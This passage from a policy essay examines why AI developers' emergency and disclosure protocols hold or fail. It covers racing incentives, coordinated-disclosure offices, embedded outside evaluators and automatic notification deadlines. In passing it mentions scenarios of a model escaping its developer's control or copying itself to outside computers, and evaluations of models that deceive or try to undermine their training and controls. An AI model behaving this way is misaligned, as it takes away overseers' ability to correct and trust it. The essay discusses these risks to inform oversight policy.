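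When this risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither company gains by changing course alone), and the leader eventually pauses to let safety research or its rival catch up. At levels in between, either racing or restraint is possible, and the outcome depends heavily on what each company expects the other to do.

In the model, two companies that are level with each other and with safety research gain from restraint, which means keeping pace with that research instead of racing forever, only if the risk from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, and α − β is the rate at which both companies' profits grow when they race. For example, if racing makes profits grow by 4% a year and safety research moves at half speed, the companies gain from restraint only if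 the risk of disaster from racing is at least 2% a year. At 1% they would rather race, because in this model they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Secrecy makes cheating more attractive, because a company that can hide a new capability for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a problem when the strongest models are internal.

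Competition is only part of the reason developers hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates it from two other causes: developers value early profits more than later ones, and some of the danger falls on others.

### Rewritten texts and missing recipients

Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it first had to apply it. This is the clearest example of a protocol's author rewriting a promise before having to keep it. The changelog in Anthropic's policy lists nine versions in less than three years, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The first version also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, as GovAI notes. That promise takes little effort to keep, and the company still has one.

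OpenAI did the opposite with Astra, applying its 2025 text while planning a revision. A fixed text doesn't guarantee compliance either. China broke the International Health Regulations, which no country can edit by itself. A company that can't rewrite an inconvenient promise might break it instead, although it would have to do so more openly.

A protocol can also fail because nobody is ready to receive a report. Mengesha warns that in a crisis, the people who most need to coordinate may be having the conversation for the first time. Something similar happened in June 2026, when Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached officials by phone. An established office with a procedure for checking such reports might have responded more proportionately.

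When the Wuhan outbreak began, WHO was about as well prepared as a recipient of outbreak reports can be. It began asking questions within a day of the first public bulletin, but it could not make China share what it knew.

None of these six explanations cleanly separates the protocols in the table that held from those that failed. The chance of discovery, q in the model, explains the results at least as well as any of the six. WHO had already asked Mexico about its outbreak, the press already knew about BLC1, and Microsoft would have noticed if Google had let its deadline pass. By contrast, outsiders could not see the NSA's stock of flaws or OpenAI's training runs, and the verdicts in those cases are partial or impossible to reach. This explanation has exceptions too, since Chainguard broke its embargo where the other vendors could see it, and Chinese officials went on withholding information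 after the world had started watching.

### What goes unrecorded

Discovery may seem more important than it is, because the table can include only cases that somebody discovered. It leaves out promises that people kept without attracting attention and dangers that stayed hidden, which also makes it unsuitable for calculating how often protocols work.

Much compliance with response protocols probably goes unnoticed. By December 2011 the United States had reported 24 events under the International Health Regulations, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. They included botulism, contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill, and WHO posted them on a secure website. Only the 2009 influenza is the sort of event that ends up in a comparison like this one. The confidential summaries that AI companies send to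 California will also be missing from such comparisons, even if every company submits them on time.

Successful concealment is harder to estimate. Anthropic overlooked its model's January break-in for seven months. Outsiders could not have distinguished this oversight from a deliberate secret, which could have lasted much longer.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) deals with part of this problem. It takes 1,901 AI incidents and checks whether the companies involved had disclosed that type of risk in their filings with the US securities regulator. Because it starts from incidents rather than disclosures, it can detect risks that companies left out. But the method works only for recorded incidents and for companies that file with the regulator.

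The meningitis study avoided this problem by looking for a change in the overall pattern of reports, so the researchers did not need to know which countries were hiding cases. It used more than 20 years of reports from 54 countries. A similar study of AI would have almost nothing to compare, because only a few companies build frontier models and they have announced very few crossed thresholds.

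## Would the proposed repairs make protocols hold?

Most proposals for repairing AI protocols deal with what happens after a company reports a danger. They would give the company an office to call and make sure the staff there know how to respond. The improvised handling of Amazon's warning about Fable 5 showed a real need for this. Fewer proposals address companies that would rather not report.

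### One office for reports

The most detailed plan is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which covers capabilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help defenders. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) modelled it loosely on the way researchers report software flaws, and refined it in interviews with 66 experts.

The process starts with a finder, who could be the developer, a contractor such as METR, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder tells the developer and a coordinator, ideally a new office in the US government. Congress would require the largest developers to report within a set time, and anyone else could report voluntarily.

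The coordinator sorts the reports by urgency and by type of danger. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting the system that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses to decide whether to "track", "attend" to or "act" on each software flaw. They warn that officials would need to agree on rough numbers first, because one might read "high" as ten expected deaths and another as a thousand.

The coordinator then passes serious reports to a standing working group led by an agency that knows the field. For nuclear weapons, that might be the Energy Department. The group checks the finding and decides what to do, such as asking the developer to guard the model's weights better or asking DNA-synthesis companies to screen their orders more strictly. Threats of hundreds of deaths or more go to the president and the National Security Council. Some dangers, such as a model that escapes its developer's control,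 don't clearly belong to any agency, so the coordinator handles those until it finds an agency to take them over.

The plan would be cheap. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter version of it, estimates that a coordinator with 15 staff could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for $8 million.

| Step | The 2024 proposal | The United States in December 2026 |
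|---|---|---|
| Finding | Companies, contractors, researchers and government testers look for dangerous capabilities | All of them do, but companies let the government test their models voluntarily |
| Reporting | Large developers must report capabilities to one office | No law requires this. California receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries |
| Triage | The coordinator ranks reports and sends them on | No office is publicly known to do this |
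| Response | Standing working groups act on each type of danger | Companies and officials make arrangements case by case, as with Project Glasswing |

The plan directly addresses the lack of a recipient for reports, but it does less about the reasons companies stay silent, which O'Brien and colleagues list. Companies fear that officials will leak their trade secrets, or that a report will prompt regulators to act against them. In some cases, checking a capability could be a crime, because the only way to prove that a model's recipe for a banned substance works is to make the substance.

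The choice of office therefore matters. Kraprayoon and colleagues preferred the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, partly because it already received reports under the 2023 executive order that Trump later rescinded. But the bureau also administers export controls, which Commerce used against Fable 5, so companies might hesitate to report bad news to it. The longer proposal also considered the government's AI safety institute, now CAISI, and noted that companies might worry less about reporting to a non-regulator. That option looks much better now than in 2024.

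### Is a capability like a software flaw?

Once a vendor has fixed a software flaw and users have installed the fix, the danger is mostly over. A dangerous capability has no equivalent fix. A developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests, but the capability usually remains in the weights, and a rival may soon train another model that has it.

O'Brien and colleagues accept this and see early reporting as a way to buy time. In their example, a company discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. It reports this to the coordinator, CISA confirms the finding, and the agencies use the model to find flaws and get them fixed. An adversary builds a similar model a year later, but its attacks achieve very little.

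A year now looks optimistic, since OpenAI roughly matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability within about two weeks. In *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino estimate that Chinese developers are roughly seven to eight months behind American ones. Defenders can fix a lot of software in a few weeks if they are told immediately, but a report held for clearance during those weeks is almost worthless.

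The analogy works best for hacking, because a model that breaks into computers mostly relies on flaws that somebody can patch. It works worse for biology, where the response might be a new vaccine or better screening of DNA orders, and would take longer. Hersman (2026) points out in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that government and industry already have ways to share warnings about cyberattacks but no established ones for biological risks. Export and nonproliferation laws can penalise a company for passing on findings that might help someone build a weapon, so its lawyers may advise it to say nothing.

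### Exchanging plans and practising them

Mengesha proposes that companies and governments show one another their plans before an emergency. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as one in which a model copies itself to outside computers but can't improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps.

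In June 2026, an exchange like this might have revealed that Commerce was willing to restrict foreign users and that Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. Someone could then have worked out a narrower response before it was needed. The plans would also be dated, making it harder for a company to loosen one quietly.

To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. This resembles the bet made by Schelling's house buyer. But the bond would have to be about $880 million with the illustrative figures in the reporting model. Someone would also have to decide whether the trigger had been met, and a company with that much at stake would try to define its trigger so narrowly that it was never met.

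Mengesha concedes that companies might file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out, that the industry might capture the panel that chooses the scenarios, and that nobody can guarantee compliance. But he argues that even partial coordination is better than none, and that a basic version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) fits similar ideas into China's official four-phase emergency system: preparation, early warning, response and recovery. Companies would prepare by publishing thresholds and safeguards, and watch for danger by testing their models regularly. During an emergency, they would restrict the model and report to the authorities. Afterwards, they would investigate without looking for someone to punish, and run tabletop exercises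 based on past incidents and near misses. The paper recommends that regulators make safety frameworks compulsory, with good reason, since none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published one.

There is little evidence on whether drills help with AI. The asteroid network had practised before it had to send a real warning, and the real one went smoothly, but the astronomers gave up almost nothing by sending it. Drills probably help most with routine problems, such as a contact who doesn't answer the phone at night or a form that needs a minister's signature. They are unlikely to make a company hold back a product it badly wants to launch. They are also easy to neglect, as happened with the yearly drills OpenAI promised.

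### The playbook after Mythos

Rosen and Covino wrote their memo after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. They propose making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American spy agencies, the central hub for information about AI risks. CAISI would share with it what it learned from companies and outside testers. The two bodies would together draw up warning signs that a dangerous capability was approaching, each tied to a response such as tighter export controls or more spending on automated defences.

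The memo also proposes a council called REACT, which would quickly bring in experts from a reserve corps already cleared for secret information. A body like that could have examined Amazon's evidence on 11 June before Commerce sent its letter. But the council would meet only when an AI incident passed a set level of severity. The Fable 5 bypass had apparently harmed nobody, so under a strict reading of that rule the council would not have met.

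The most useful recommendation may be that CAISI should negotiate agreements to test models that companies use only internally. The existing agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release. Testing internal models would help close the gap left by company promises that apply at release, though the tests would still be voluntary.

A serious drawback of an intelligence hub is that officials who learned of a model that can break into foreign networks might prefer to use it quietly before warning everyone who was vulnerable. Such a model would be useful to spies, as EternalBlue was. Hersman proposes a separate centre for sharing classified threat information, starting with biology, and would keep it out of foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement.

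### Assessors inside the companies

One proposed change is already under way, with outside assessors starting to work in company offices. Its supporters argue that testers who see a model only at the end of development arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier.

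Anthropic has started giving a team from METR the kind of access that employees have, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR will publish its results and that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

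A month later, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

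OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of this pledge.

The power to redact is less worrying if readers know when a company has used it. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The harm from a delay is harder to prevent. If OpenAI could hold back a finding until after a launch, the public would learn about the danger too late to object.

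Assessors have shown that they will criticise a company that gives them access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought gave little information about the overall risk. METR's website also lists its independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. This is valuable because Anthropic's remaining promise to pause depends partly on the size of that speedup, and until recently outsiders mostly had to take the company's word for it.

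Gyges (2026), the harshest critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same building as some of them. Anthropic compares the assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't tell its regulator to leave.

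METR can't stop a launch, as Gyges says, but he underrates what it can do by watching. Six people with access to internal tools make a broken promise harder to hide. How much harder depends on where they are allowed to look. Apollo and Transluce are studying how OpenAI's models behave, so neither has the job of checking whether a model has crossed a hacking threshold. If assessors find something alarming, publishing a report is a slow and very public way to raise it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

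### A deadline that runs by itself

Project Zero's deadline is effective largely because publication is what happens if nobody intervenes. In most AI protocols, if nobody intervenes, outsiders hear nothing.

The hypothetical company with the power-network model could make notification the default. It could give an outside assessor its test results as they came in. If nobody had ruled out the capability after ten working days, the assessor would notify the government institute, so a committee that couldn't agree would no longer cause a delay. Any manager who wanted to stop the notice would have to object in writing.

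Having an outsider send the notice matters because Anthropic missed a disclosure deadline that its own staff were responsible for meeting. Some companies don't want a fixed deadline at all. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, states: "We do not commit to strict publication timelines."

OpenAI has a point, because publication may still be unsafe when a deadline expires, and even Project Zero made exceptions. An automatic notice about an AI capability should therefore go privately to an official who can act on it, and publication should come later.

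The same device could restrain governments. An emergency order like the one against Fable 5 could expire after, say, five days unless officials gave the company written evidence. Commerce could still have acted on the first night, but would have found it harder to keep the models offline for 18 days while it negotiated about other things. Officials might renew every order, but they would have to give their reasons in writing.

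### Protecting whoever reports

Other countries suspended flights from South Africa after it reported Omicron, and OpenAI faced a lawsuit after it gave a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in. Several proposals would reduce the penalties for such disclosures. Hersman wants firm rules against using shared threat information to punish the company that supplied it, and some relief from liability and export controls. O'Brien and colleagues point to a 2015 American law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. The EU's code of practice already states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

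The meningitis study is some evidence that rewards work, but the sums involved in AI are much larger. In the reporting model's example, a government would have to cut the cost of reporting by about $440 million to get a selfish company to report. Legal protection can remove the risk of a lawsuit, but the company would still lose sales by delaying its launch.

If the government paid companies for those lost sales, it would be rewarding them for building dangerous models. Mengesha suggests giving companies with good response plans better access to public computing or government contracts. That would be easier to defend because every developer could earn it by preparing well.

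Protection can also go too far. A company that knew its agents were attacking someone might report quickly to escape the consequences. The law could avoid this by barring prosecutors from using the report against the company while still letting them bring a case over the attack. Any protection should also exclude deliberately false reports, because the June order showed how much damage a warning about another company's model can do.

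### A judge with no stake in the launch

An outside decision-maker would not share a chief executive's interest in launching on time. METR's template already gives an outside organisation a say, and Mengesha proposes that an independent panel with rotating members choose the scenarios and set the audit standard.

But an outsider with nothing to gain from a launch can still judge badly. The Commerce Department had no financial stake in Fable 5, yet it never published the evidence for its order. An outsider may also be too cautious. It will be blamed if it approves a dangerous model, but if it holds back a useful one, few people will notice the software flaws that go unfixed as a result.

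Splitting the decision in two would help. Technical experts outside the company could rule on whether the trigger had been met, and publish their reasoning where that was safe. The protocol would then determine the response, or publicly accountable officials would choose it. This split would have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It would not help with a rule that requires very little once the trigger is met, such as the one in Google's first framework.

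No major developer has given an outsider the power to block a release. A law could grant that power, but Congress has not even passed a reporting requirement.

### False alarms and unwanted readers

Every proposal to act sooner will produce more false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models tested are dangerous, and the tests catch 95% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the rest. The tests will flag 19 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. If every alarm stopped a launch, companies would soon demand weaker tests. Mengesha notes that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards.

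A private notice is far less disruptive than a halt, so it makes sense to send one on weak evidence and save the halt for stronger evidence. But notices still take staff time to handle. Companies that fear punishment for staying silent may report everything, and if 15 staff received 1,000 reports a year, each would have to handle more than one a week. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to the American hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing the reports it receives.

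Warnings can also reach the wrong people. A thief who reads that a model can break into power networks learns which weights are worth stealing, and a rival learns that such a model can be built. O'Brien and colleagues write that their system works only if attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get hold of a model that has it. Each new recipient makes both conditions harder to meet. A central office would be an especially attractive target, because it would hold a list of the most dangerous models and what they could do.

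CERT/CC's record of very few leaks suggests that this risk is manageable if only a few people are told and they get few details. A coordinator would need to know what a model can do, how sure the testers are and who is guarding the weights, but it wouldn't need the weights or a working attack. Secrecy is also risky, because a rival that doesn't know about a danger may release the same capability without safeguards.
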